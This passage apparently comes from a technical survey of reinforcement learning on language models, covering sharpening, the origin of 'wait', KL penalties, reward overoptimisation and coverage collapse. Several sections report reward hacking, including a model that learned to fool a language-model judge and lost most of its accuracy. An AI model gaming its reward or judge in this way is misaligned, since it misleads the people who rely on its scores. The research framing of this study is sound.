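A narrower form of the confinement view holds that reinforcement learning only sharpens the base model, making the completions it already favours more probable. Sampling from a sharpened version of the base model can test this without training. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used a method designed to draw each completion in proportion to the fourth power of its probability, so a completion that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable.

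They compared this with GRPO training on Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with only pretraining. The table gives the share of answers that were correct.

| | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, ordinary sampling | 71.1% | 10.0% | 9.6% |
| Base model, most likely token each time | 71.8% | 16.7% | 13.3% |
| Base model, sharpened sampling | 73.5% | 9.6% | 13.8% |
| Base model with borrowed tokens | 85.3% | 23.1% | 21.0% |
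| Model after reinforcement learning | 84.4% | 23.1% | 22.9% |

Sharpening helped a little on MATH-500, where the base model usually gets the answer right. On the AIME contest problems, it did no better overall than always taking the most likely token. The sampling method may partly explain the AIME result, since it only approximates its target and raised the share of responses without a final answer from 12% to 22%.

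Sharpening should also fail on hard problems for a simpler reason, which is that it favours the base model's most likely answer even when that answer is wrong. In the 7 × 8 example, the base model gives the wrong answer "54" a probability of 60% and the right answer "56" only 10%. Raising these probabilities to the fourth power and renormalising increases "54" to 94% and cuts "56" to 0.07%. Reinforcement learning favours answers that score well, whether or not the base model favours them. The experiment is therefore good evidence against the claim that training only sharpens, but not against the weaker claim that training amplifies correct answers the base model already samples occasionally.

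The fourth row of the table comes from a second experiment, in which Zhang and colleagues ran the base and trained models on the same text and compared their most likely next tokens. They used the trained model's token where the two differed and sampled from the base model everywhere else. The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, yet accuracy on 120 AIME problems from four years rose from the base model's 10.0% to 18.4%, compared with 19.3% for the trained model alone. The combination therefore recovered 90.5% of the gain from training, with a 95% confidence interval of 77% to 109%.

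A small share of tokens can do this because each one changes the context for every token after it. Responses with borrowed tokens averaged about 6,200 tokens, almost twice the length of the base model's, so 4% still means roughly 250 replacements per response.

The trained model usually opens with "Alright", and forcing the base model to start with this word recovered 35% of the gain. Later choices contributed more. In successful solutions to problems that the base model failed 16 times, three quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording. Openings and pause words such as "Wait" made up less than 3%. Inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule cut accuracy to 4.5%, so the benefit depends on where such words occur.

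The base model probably already ranked most of these choices highly. *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (Wei, Su and colleagues, 2026) examined the positions where training had changed two other models' token probabilities most. In 89% to 99% of cases, the trained model's first choice was already among the base model's top three. There were exceptions at the start of responses. After training on instruction-following, the most likely opening token for AIME problems was one that had averaged only 1.9% and 0.4% probability in the base models.

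The probability of a solution is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so a solution made of common steps can still be rare. Training that only makes some of these steps more likely could therefore let a model solve a problem that the base model almost never solves. Such problems can't be the majority on AIME, since Qwen3-4B-Base solved 62% of the problems with 256 attempts.

At 256 attempts, the trained model solved 61% of the problems and no longer had an advantage over the base model, as Yue and colleagues' results predict. The base model with tokens borrowed from the trained model solved 67.5%, which is significantly better than the trained model but narrowly misses statistical significance against the base model alone. The borrowed tokens therefore helped on some problems that the trained model rarely solved, probably because the base model's more varied text gave them more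 starting points. As Zhang and colleagues note, this doesn't establish that training created reasoning paths the base model lacked, because the result comes from combining the two models.

### The "aha moment" and the origin of "wait"

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the most famous example of apparently new behaviour. DeepSeek trained it by applying GRPO directly to a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without first fine-tuning on supervised reasoning examples. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), DeepSeek reported that responses grew longer, accuracy rose, and at one point the model began to reconsider what it had already written, which DeepSeek called an "aha moment". Words such as "wait" and "alternatively" often mark these reconsiderations. *SRPO* (2025) describes a similar trend in another run, with little checking or reflection early in training and clear backtracking later.

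Some reflective behaviour appears before reinforcement learning. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) tested DeepSeek-V3-Base on 500 mathematics questions and found a fair number of responses containing words such as "Aha" and "wait". R1-Zero used such words more often, but its responses containing them were not necessarily more accurate. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) observed models correcting flawed reasoning partway through pretraining. In one test, a model given its own wrong reasoning followed by "Wait," wrote that it had made a mistake.

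Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, traced the word "wait" through the training histories of many openly available models. Their main test was 18 reinforcement-learning runs starting from pretrained models in which the word was practically absent. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but in 17 of the 18 runs "wait" stayed below 0.05 occurrences per 1,000 tokens, and no other opening such as "hmm" or "hold on" took its place.

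The first three rows below come from these 18 runs. The other models already used the word before reinforcement learning.

| Model | MATH-500 accuracy | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | 10.8% → 91.4% | 0 → under 0.01 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 21.4% → 75.8% | 0 → under 0.01 |
| General-Reasoner-Qwen3-4B | 71.2% → 79.0% | under 0.01 → 0.29 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 52.3% → 84.9% | 5.07 → 12.68 |
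| MiMo-7B | 65.8% → 76.4% | 4.95 → 6.62 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, after imitating examples with "Wait" | 41.0% → 77.6% | 7.52 → 0 |

Some of the accuracy gains reflect better formatting. The base model behind Open-Reasoner-Zero, for example, scores low partly because of the prompt template.

Models usually learn to write "wait" from training data. OLMo-3 wrote it at most 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens during pretraining and 4.03 times after mid-training, a later stage whose data included reasoning text. Of 14 models that didn't use the word at first, 13 began using it after supervised training on reasoning text. R1-Zero fits the same pattern, because its base model already wrote "wait" and reinforcement learning made the word several times as common.

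General-Reasoner is the one exception among the 18 runs, and even its training didn't require going outside the base model's practical support. The base model wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens. If completions averaged 1,000 tokens, about one in 430 would contain the word, which is easily common enough for it to appear in training.

The runs behind the other 17 results may still have sampled "wait". The base model behind Open-Reasoner-Zero didn't write it once in 424,454 tokens, but by the rule of three its true rate could still be as high as about one in 140,000. At that rate, a run that samples 512,000 completions of 1,000 tokens would produce the word about 3,600 times. Perhaps "wait" didn't help these models enough for training to make it more common. In the last row of the table, reinforcement learning eliminated "Wait", which had been common, while accuracy nearly doubled.

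Kou and colleagues measured use of the word "wait", but a model can check its work without writing it. They also tested how OLMo-3 used the word by inserting arithmetic errors into partial solutions. Before reinforcement learning, the model wrote "wait" shortly after 47% of the errors and after 20% of correct passages. Afterwards, the figures were 74% and 25%. The model already used the word before reinforcement learning, and training made it a more sensitive response to errors, with somewhat more false alarms.

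### Where the findings conflict, and what pass@k cannot show

Many of these results are compatible because they measure different things. Pass@1 measures reliability, pass@k at a large k measures coverage, and the frequency of "wait" measures wording. A model can become far more reliable on graph colouring while losing the ability to solve some other problems, and it can become much better at mathematics without starting to use self-correcting phrases such as "wait".

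Researchers disagree about whether training lets a model solve problems that its base model can't. Yue and colleagues say it doesn't, while Wu and colleagues and Chen and colleagues report some gains. Their measurements differ less than their conclusions, since all three find few gains and more losses in ordinary runs. Chen and colleagues' experiments suggest that the losses depend heavily on which problems the trainer emphasises, which would make them a flaw of current methods rather than a limit on reinforcement learning. *SRPO* and Kou and colleagues also disagree about whether reinforcement learning makes a model reflect visibly, although they counted different phrases and studied different runs.

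A pass@k comparison alone can't settle the dispute, partly because no value of $k$ is correct. ProRL has a large lead on hard graph colouring at one attempt and none at 2,048. With enough attempts, any model would solve everything, as Yue and colleagues acknowledge for random tokens. The sampling settings also matter. Yue and colleagues trained their models at a temperature of 1 but tested them at 0.6 and discarded the least likely tokens, so their tests excluded some text that training could have sampled.

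pass@k also records only whether an answer passes the checker. If the base model solves a problem by trying every case and the trained model learns a short proof, both count as solving it, and the new method leaves no trace in the score. The composition experiments avoided this by making the new method necessary. The small model that learned to merge steps, for instance, could not have solved the hardest problems within its token limit without doing so.

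Finally, pass@k can hide a gain in reliability that makes a new behaviour possible. If a model can already do each step of a task occasionally, making the steps reliable hardly changes the pass@k of each step at large k, but it can enable the model to complete the whole task.

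## What the KL penalty and the reference model prevent, and what they do not

Policy-gradient training can make a rare behaviour common whether or not the developers want it. The usual safeguard is the KL penalty, which pulls the policy back towards a frozen reference model. A strong penalty keeps text fluent and outweighs the reward for some rare behaviours, but at the strengths common in recent reasoning models, it rules out very little.

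### The penalty and its direction

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained GPT-2 on human judgements of its text and replaced the plain reward $r$ with

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the policy makes a completion 1,000 times as probable as the reference model does, the logarithm of the ratio is 6.9, and at $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty subtracts 0.69 from the reward. A completion that the policy makes less probable than the reference model does receives a small bonus instead.

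The average of this logarithm over the policy's own completions is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference model. It is measured in nats, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

Because the KL penalty is averaged over what the policy writes, it is much larger for making a rare behaviour common than for dropping alternatives. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) notes that the divergence becomes very large when the policy gives a high probability to something the reference model almost never does. Making a one-in-a-million behaviour certain gives a divergence of 13.8 nats. If the reference model uses two methods equally often and the policy always uses the first, the divergence is 0.69 nats. Never using a method that the reference model uses 10% of the time gives 0.11 nats. If the average ran over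 the reference model's completions instead, completely abandoning a method in either example would make the divergence infinite.

### The best policy under a penalty

For a given reward and penalty, one can write down the policy that scores best. Define

$$\pi^\star(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^\star/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z$. Substituting this for the reward in the penalised objective cancels the reference model and leaves

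$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^\star)$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the policy, and the second is largest when the policy equals $\pi^\star$. The optimal policy is therefore the reference model's probability multiplied by $\exp(\text{reward}/\beta)$, then normalised.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) read this formula as Bayes' rule in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. The reference model is the prior, the exponential of the reward is the evidence, and the optimum is the posterior. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof and notes that the same mathematics justifies variational inference, a standard way to approximate a posterior.

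At the optimum of the KL-penalised objective, two completions with the same reward keep the relative probabilities they had under the reference model, so the penalty preserves variety among equally good answers. Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring completions, and nothing in the objective favours spreading it evenly among them. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse. They stress that it would happen even with a perfect reward and unlimited exploration, because putting any probability on a completion that is less than the best lowers the average reward, which the plain objective maximises.

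The formula also means that no finite reward can turn a positive probability into zero. If a harmful behaviour has a probability of 1% under the reference model and gets a reward 1 lower than everything else, the optimal policy at $\beta = 0.1$ still produces it about once in two million completions. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) concludes that, near the optimum, making harmful outputs even rarer must lower the penalised reward.

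### When a rare behaviour becomes worthwhile

Suppose a behaviour has probability $p$ under the reference model and earns $\Delta$ more than everything else. At the optimum, its odds are the original odds times $e^{\Delta/\beta}$. For a reward edge of 1, this gives:

| $\beta$ | Starts at 1 in 1,000 | Starts at 1 in a million | Starts at 1 in a trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13% | 0.015% | 0.00000001% |
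| 0.1 | 96% | 2.2% | 0.000002% |
| 0.05 | over 99.99% | 99.8% | 0.05% |
| 0.03 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 99.7% |

The penalty works almost like a switch. Halving $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.05 takes the one-in-a-million behaviour from 2.2% of completions to nearly all of them. The behaviour reaches one half when $e^{1/\beta}$ equals $1/p$, to a very good approximation, so the crossover is at

$$\beta = \frac{1}{\ln(1/p)}$$

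which is about 0.072 for one in a million. Because of the logarithm, a behaviour that is a million times rarer still needs only half that $\beta$ to become worthwhile. Ziegler and colleagues used values of 0.03 and 0.1 for summarisation, on either side of the crossover for a one-in-a-million behaviour, although their rewards were on a different scale and only the ratio of reward to $\beta$ matters.

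The KL divergence of 13.8 nats also looks small in a long completion, where it averages 0.014 nats per token over 1,000 tokens, but it may all come from one early choice. Suppose the policy opens its working with a Latin word that the reference model would almost never write there. The reference model computes its later probabilities from the same text, and after a Latin opening it assigns more probability to Latin, so the rest of the solution adds little divergence. A habit that recurs throughout the text adds more. Raising an ordinary word's frequency from one in a million tokens to one in a hundred adds about 0.08 nats per token, or 82 nats over 1,000 tokens, even though every sentence may read normally.

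Traits that come in degrees behave differently, because even a fairly strong penalty permits levels that the starting model almost never produces. In the earlier example, the number of re-checks, $x$, follows a bell curve with mean 3 and standard deviation 1, and each re-check earns a reward of 1. Multiplying that curve by $e^{x/\beta}$ raises its mean by $1/\beta$ and leaves its width unchanged. At $\beta = 0.1$, the optimum is a mean of 13 re-checks, which the unpenalised run reached after 20 updates.

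In this example the penalty eventually stops the growth. A shift of $s$ produces a KL divergence of $s^2/2$ nats, so each further re-check adds more penalty than the last but the same reward. The reward gained is $\sqrt{2\,\text{KL}}$, so limiting the KL divergence also limits the reward. Korbak and colleagues mention that experimenters had found reward rising roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, and that the Bayesian view did not yet explain why. A normal distribution of rewards would produce exactly that relationship.

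### What a finite run reaches

The optimum is the policy that training would settle on with unlimited sampling. At $\beta = 0.05$, that policy produces the one-in-a-million behaviour 99.8% of the time, but a run that never samples the behaviour can't reinforce it and so won't reach the optimum.

The KL penalty barely changes the length of the plateau before a rare behaviour becomes common. In the one-logit model, it multiplies the gradient by $1 - \beta(z - z_0)$, where $z_0$ is the starting logit. This factor is 1 at the start, because the policy and the reference model are identical. For a behaviour that starts at a probability of 0.1%, with $\beta = 0.05$, the factor has fallen by only 3.5% when the probability has doubled, and by about a third when it reaches one half. The penalty also slows the growth of the re-checking trait. After 20 updates, the mean is 13 without the penalty and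 9.4 with $\beta = 0.1$, and the penalised mean then keeps rising slowly towards 13.

Ziegler and colleagues compared their trained policies with the theoretical optimum in a test where a classifier supplied the reward. They estimated the optimum by sampling many continuations from the original model and reweighting them by the exponential of the reward. After two million training continuations, the policies were well short of the optimum, and longer training closed most of the gap. The policies' reward kept rising at larger KL divergences, where the original model wrote the relevant texts so rarely that estimating the optimum by sampling was impractical.

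### Fluent text with the wrong content

Ziegler and colleagues used the KL penalty to keep the outputs varied and to keep the policy near the texts on which the reward model had learned to predict human choices. In the tasks where people judged only the style of a continuation, they also relied on it to keep the text coherent and on topic.

Samples from a run without the KL penalty show that the reward alone did not keep the text coherent. The reward came from a classifier of positive reviews, and the policy ended up writing strings such as "These These These sound flowed instantly". With the penalty, its continuations remained ordinary prose.

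A model can stay fluent and still produce text that people rate very badly, as one coding error showed. A change to the code reversed the sign of the reward, so the model trained towards what people had rated worst. This would usually produce gibberish, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, and the combined effect still held the model close to natural language. Labellers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model quickly learned to write nothing else, however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem only after the run had finished.

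The penalty worked as designed here. The reference model presumably gave explicit passages a modest probability, because such passages are fluent and the model had been trained on web pages and then on books. In the normal runs, the trainer adjusted $\beta$ to hold the policy 6 or 10 nats from the reference model, depending on the task. With 10 nats, the policy can always produce a behaviour that the reference model shows once in 22,000 completions. With 6 nats, it can do the same for a behaviour shown once in 400. The penalty depends only on how probable a text is under the reference model, so it is the same for a harmful text and a harmless one of equal probability.

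### Reward against distance

If the reward only approximates what the developers want, it makes sense to track how far the policy moves from the reference model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens as this distance grows. Human labels were too expensive for the experiment, so a large reward model replaced the human judges. The researchers used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then trained policies on the smaller models' scores and evaluated the policies with the large model, treating its score as the ground truth.

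The small model's score kept rising during training. The true score rose at first and then fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, the true score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the reward model and its training data. The curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ and returns to the starting model's level at $d = e^{a/b}$. If the formula holds that far out, a policy that has gone 7.4 times as far in KL divergence as the best one is no better than an untrained model, whatever the constants. Larger reward models and more labels raised the peak.

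*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that train directly on pairs of answers, without a separate reward model.

Gao and colleagues found that the penalty did little to improve this trade-off. At any given distance from the reference model, policies trained with and without the penalty had the same true score, but those trained with it scored higher on the small reward model. The penalty only made training settle earlier, much like stopping the run early. They warn that the result may be sensitive to the training settings.

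"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" questions whether KL divergence is a good measure of the amount of optimisation. Choosing the best of 60,000 samples moves a policy only about 10 nats from its starting model, while reinforcement learning moves it much further for the same improvement. Some changes increase the KL divergence without affecting the reward, and a small, targeted change can alter behaviour a great deal while keeping the divergence low.

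More recent experiments found the KL penalty more useful when the reward is easy to exploit. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with different rewards. The chat figures below are win rates against reference answers, and the others are accuracies on grade-school mathematics.

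| Task, reward and model size | Before | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, reward model, 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Mathematics, language-model judge, 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| Mathematics, answer checker, 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Mathematics, answer checker, 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |

In the second row, the unpenalised model learned to fool the judge and lost nearly all its accuracy. The penalty prevented that. When a program checked the answers, the models had much less opportunity to fool the checker, and the penalty made no difference to the larger model and limited the smaller one's improvement.

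Gradient regularisation, in the last column, penalises the size of the policy gradient. It favours solutions where small changes to the weights hardly change the reward, and it does not limit the distance from the starting model. Its better results suggest that closeness to the starting model matters only as a rough proxy for the reward's accuracy on the texts the policy now writes. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a method that directly models where the reward model is reliable. This method avoided over-optimisation at larger KL divergences than those at which the ordinary penalty failed.

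### Heavy-tailed reward errors

A small KL divergence can't guarantee a good result if the reward is sometimes very wrong. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove this for rewards that are heavy-tailed under the reference model, meaning that the probability of extreme scores falls more slowly than any exponential. With such a reward, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average score while its KL divergence from the reference model is arbitrarily close to zero.

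Suppose the share of the reference model's completions that score above $t$ falls as $1/t^2$, so that one in a trillion scores above a million. A policy could write such completions once in 100,000 times and otherwise copy the reference model. This would raise its average score by at least 10, with a KL divergence from the reference model of only about 0.00015 nats. If the extreme scores come from errors in the reward, the policy is no more useful than before, since 99,999 of every 100,000 completions are unchanged. If the reward is instead light-tailed, with the share above $t$ falling as $e^{-t}$, raising the average score by 10 requires a KL divergence of at least 7.6 nats.

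The theorem shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think the reward and the divergence would more likely both grow during training, which leaves room for real improvement. They also prove that if the error and the true quality are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty can make the optimal policy's true quality arbitrarily high. They concede that independence probably fails in practice.

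Real reward models look light-tailed so far. Kwa and colleagues scored tens of thousands of random and model-written texts with two open reward models and found roughly bell-shaped distributions, apart from one ambiguous case. They also searched for texts with extreme scores. Making the highest-scoring text 1% of a model's outputs would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

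A pass-or-fail reward is bounded, so this particular failure can't occur with it. A policy can't gain 10 by doing something once in 100,000 times if the most that any completion earns is 1. It would have to use an exploit often, which would incur a larger KL penalty, but the crossover calculation shows that the added reward may be well above that penalty.

### Coverage collapse

Besides failing to stop the unwanted behaviours described above, the KL penalty can also fail to preserve good ones. The penalty for dropping alternatives is so small that a policy can lose the best answers its base model gave.

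Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. The best earns 1 and has a probability of 15%, a nearly perfect one earns 0.9 and has 75%, and a worthless one earns 0 and has 10%. The average reward is 0.825. At a learning rate of 1, one average update raises the average reward to 0.835 but lowers the best answer's probability from 15% to 14.8%. The nearly perfect answer has a smaller advantage than the best one, but the model gives it five times as often, so its logit rises more.

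In this example the loss is slight, and it reverses once the worthless answer has nearly disappeared. Huang and colleagues construct a case in which it is far larger. The base model needs at most six samples on average to produce a best response, so best-of-N sampling would soon find one. Under REINFORCE, average reward rises at every step while the probability of a best response becomes exponentially small. Training then stalls on a long plateau because the gradient towards the best response has almost vanished, and the number of updates needed grows exponentially as the allowed shortfall in reward shrinks. They call this coverage collapse.

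The proof that coverage collapses uses exact gradients, a single prompt and a separate logit for each response, so neither sampling noise nor interference between prompts can explain the collapse. The proof also holds for any strength of KL penalty towards the base model. Getting close to the best possible reward requires a weak penalty, which pulls the policy back noticeably only after coverage has already collapsed. The KL divergence is averaged over the policy's own responses, so a policy that no longer produces a response with a starting probability of one in six can have a divergence of only 0.18 nats.

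A proof of this kind shows that collapse can happen, but not how often. Huang and colleagues expect collapse to persist in real training because their example is so simple. The falling pass@256 scores of trained models would be consistent with that, but could have other causes, such as interference between problems.

### Resetting the reference model

The remedy that Huang and colleagues propose is to replace the reference model with the latest policy at intervals. Each round of training then has a strong penalty, which keeps the policy close to where the round began and makes the optimisation easy. The next round starts from the new position. If every round reaches its optimum, the policy after $t$ rounds is

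$$\pi_t(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\,e^{t\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

This is the optimum for a single penalty of strength $\beta/t$ towards the base model, as Ackermann and colleagues also show. With $\beta = 0.2$ and a reward edge of 1, a one-in-a-million behaviour would develop like this:

| Rounds completed | Probability of the behaviour |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.015% |
| 2 | 2.2% |
| 3 | 77% |
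| 4 | 99.8% |

A fixed penalty of this strength would have kept the behaviour at 0.015% permanently. When the reference model is reset between rounds, the penalty limits how far the policy moves in each round but not in total, so after the first reset it no longer keeps the model near its starting point. The mean number of re-checks would likewise rise by 5 in every round.

In return, the policy keeps its coverage of the best responses. Huang and colleagues prove that if each round comes close enough to its optimum, on most prompts every policy along the way gives the best responses at least half the probability the base model gave them. For versions of PPO and GRPO with resets, the number of samples and updates needed then grows only polynomially with the accuracy required. These full guarantees assume a model far simpler than a real network, in which training adjusts weights on fixed features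 and the reward is a weighted sum of the same features.

Training methods with the same theoretical optimum can produce different results. When Ackermann and colleagues trained models to summarise forum posts, a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model reached a 78.1% win rate with resets, compared with 62.2% with a tuned fixed penalty. No weaker fixed penalty matched the resets, although in theory one should have had the same optimum. Resets also did clearly better for two of the other three models and made no real difference for the third. In the chat experiments, they did about as well as a fixed penalty or slightly worse. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the gains to flatter optima, where the reward model is more accurate, rather than to better coverage.

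Resets have not eliminated the loss of coverage. ProRL used both a KL penalty and resets, but in the comparison by Wu and colleagues, its models still lost more solvable questions than they gained.

### What developers do now

Practice has changed a lot since the penalties of 2019. According to Ackermann and colleagues, the teams behind GLM-4.5 and OLMo dropped the KL penalty when training with rule-based rewards so that the model could move further from its base, while the Kimi team kept it for stability. *DeepTool* (2026), which trains models to use tools while they reason, sets the KL coefficient to zero.

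The main argument for dropping the KL penalty is that a program that checks answers is hard to exploit, so the penalty mostly slows learning. According to *Learn from the Gap* (2026), many recent methods also omit the penalty because they already clip their updates. But the clipping limit resets with each batch, so it can't replace a fixed reference model.

DeepSeek kept the penalty but made it weak. For a 32-billion-parameter version of R1-Zero built on Qwen, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports a KL coefficient of 0.001 and a new reference model every 400 steps. If the formula for the optimum applied directly, an extra reward of 1 would outweigh the penalty for any behaviour with a starting probability above about 10⁻⁴³⁴. This estimate is rough because GRPO rescales its advantages, but a penalty this weak can't be what keeps rare behaviours out.

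For long training runs, *Scaling Up RL* (2025) combines a KL penalty with periodic resets of the reference model to counter unstable training and a loss of variety in token choices. Huang and colleagues cite another reason for resets from ProRL's developers, who found that the penalty towards a fixed reference model can come to dominate the training objective and slow the policy's progress. According to Huang and colleagues, the method used for the Kimi models has a similar effect without a separate reset, because each round's objective ties the policy to its most recent version.

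Some penalties keep the policy close to the one that generated the current batch of samples, rather than to the starting model. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) used such a penalty when training small models from scratch. Without it, GRPO's errors increased during training when the only reward came at the end.

How much the KL penalty's strength matters also depends on the source of the reward. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) tests a reward computed without an outside check of the answers. Changing the penalty's strength hardly affected accuracy on math problems like those in training but had a large effect on programming tasks.

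Two runs with the same coefficient may still apply different penalties. Many GRPO programs add an estimate of the divergence to the training loss instead of subtracting the penalty from the reward. The usual estimate for each token is $u - \ln u - 1$, where $u$ is the token's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the policy. This estimate averages to the correct KL divergence, but with samples from the current policy, its gradient averages to that of the divergence in the opposite direction at each position, which penalises dropping tokens that the reference model favours. The calculations above assume a penalty in the reward, so they apply only loosely to this form. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) compared the options on a 7-billion-parameter model and found that the versions with correct gradients always did better.

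### Staying close without a penalty

Dropping the KL penalty has done less damage than expected, partly because policy-gradient training tends to keep the model near its starting point even without it. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, using either supervised examples or GRPO with no KL penalty, and repeated this with dozens of settings. At equal performance on the new task, the models trained with reinforcement learning kept nearly all of their earlier abilities, while the supervised models lost a good deal.

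The KL divergence between the old and new models, measured on the new task, predicted how much a model forgot. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment, whichever training method had produced the model, and 71% for the language models. The best predictor was the divergence averaged over the base model's outputs, which grows when a policy drops alternatives. The divergence in the direction that the usual penalty measures predicted forgetting almost as well, explaining 93% of the variation in the image experiment.

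The divergence seems to stay small because the model trains on its own samples. A version of REINFORCE that learned only from correct samples forgot about as little as GRPO, so penalising wrong answers wasn't essential. A method that used both good and bad examples from outside sources behaved like supervised training. Supervised training can also keep the divergence small with the right examples. In the image experiment, when Shenfeld and colleagues trained on the correct labels nearest to the base model's own output, the model forgot even less than with reinforcement learning.

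Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, a policy gradient with right-or-wrong rewards converges to the fully successful policy closest to the starting model. If the model can represent any distribution, that policy is the starting model with its wrong answers removed and its right answers kept in their original proportions. They describe each round of training as filtering out the failures and then fitting what remains. Plain gradient steps don't follow this path exactly. If two correct answers start at 20% and 10%, one average update at a learning rate of 1 takes them to 25.4% and 11.9%, so the more common answer gains proportionally more. The tendency to stay close to the starting model is therefore weaker than the theorem suggests, and coverage collapse is an extreme case of the same drift towards answers that are already common.

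The distance to the nearest fully successful policy also depends on which behaviour earns the reward. If the starting model is right 10% of the time, that policy is 2.3 nats away. If only a one-in-a-million behaviour earns the reward, it is 13.8 nats away, and even that nearest policy shows the behaviour every time. If the reward keeps rising with the amount of some trait, no policy is fully successful, and a run without a KL penalty can keep moving away from the starting model as long as more of the trait earns more reward. The experiments covered moderate-sized models and rewards for correct answers, so they provide little evidence about such cases.

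## How features that earn no reward are reinforced anyway

A model trained on arithmetic with a right-or-wrong reward may end up writing "voilà" far more often than before, even though the program that checks the answers ignores that word. This can happen because one reward applies to the whole completion, including the tokens that had little to do with the result, which are most of them.

### One score for every token

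Under GRPO, every token receives the advantage of the completion that contains it (Chen, Li and colleagues, *Exploration vs Exploitation*, 2025). If a correct completion has an advantage of +1, so do its decisive step, its commas, any interjection such as "voilà" and any mistake that the model later corrected. *EP-GRPO* (2026) reports that wrong tokens in correct completions often get positive advantages, and correct tokens in failed completions often get negative ones. An experiment in the same paper replaced 5% of the tokens in each solution with random ones. Replacing the tokens the model had been least certain about reduced accuracy more than 3.5 times as much as replacing those it had been most certain about, so a few choices matter much more than the rest.

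This crude rule still works on average. Suppose that at some point in a text the model writes "voilà" with probability $q$. The average push on the word's logit is

$$q(1-q)\left(\bar{R}_{\text{with}} - \bar{R}_{\text{without}}\right)$$

where the two averages are the rewards of completions that continue from that point with and without the word. If the word makes no difference to the reward, the push is zero. The word can nevertheless become more common in three ways:

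- **The reward favours it.** A reward model trained on human preferences may give slightly higher scores to cheerful answers, although nobody intended this. Deliberate-looking exploits are an extreme form of the same problem.
- **It is correlated with success.** Suppose the model uses a careful method in 10% of its answers and a hasty one in the rest, and writes "voilà" in 80% of the careful answers and 20% of the hasty ones. If training raises the share of careful answers to 90%, the word's overall frequency rises from 26% to 74%, even if its probability within each method never changes.
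- **Chance carries it along.** The word happens to appear in more of the sampled successes than failures.

An early word can also affect which method the model uses next, in which case it does contribute to success. This seems to be how the opening "Alright" recovered about a third of one model's gain from training.

### Luck in small samples

Suppose that four of eight completions are right, and that four of the eight contain "voilà". If the word has nothing to do with success, it appears in two right answers and two wrong ones in 36 of the 70 equally likely arrangements, or 51%. In the remaining 49%, the update changes the word's probability even though the word is unrelated to success. If three right answers and one wrong answer contain it, an update with a learning rate of 1 raises its logit by 0.25 and its probability from 50% to 56%. The opposite split is equally likely and lowers the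 logit by the same amount.

Sampling more completions makes these accidental pushes smaller. For a word with a 50% probability, the typical push is about 0.18 with eight completions and 0.018 with 800. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) also derives that this noise is inversely proportional to the square root of the group size, and compares it to genetic drift, through which a gene with no benefit can spread in a small population.

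Accidental pushes only partly cancel over many updates. They add up like the steps of a random walk, so after 100 updates of equal size the typical displacement is ten times one step. A word that really increases reward also gets a consistent push, which adds up to 100 times its size over the same period and eventually outweighs the noise. A useless word gets no consistent push, and without a KL penalty nothing pulls it back to its original frequency. The steps shrink as a word becomes very rare or nearly universal, so a word that drifts to either extreme tends to stay there for a long time.

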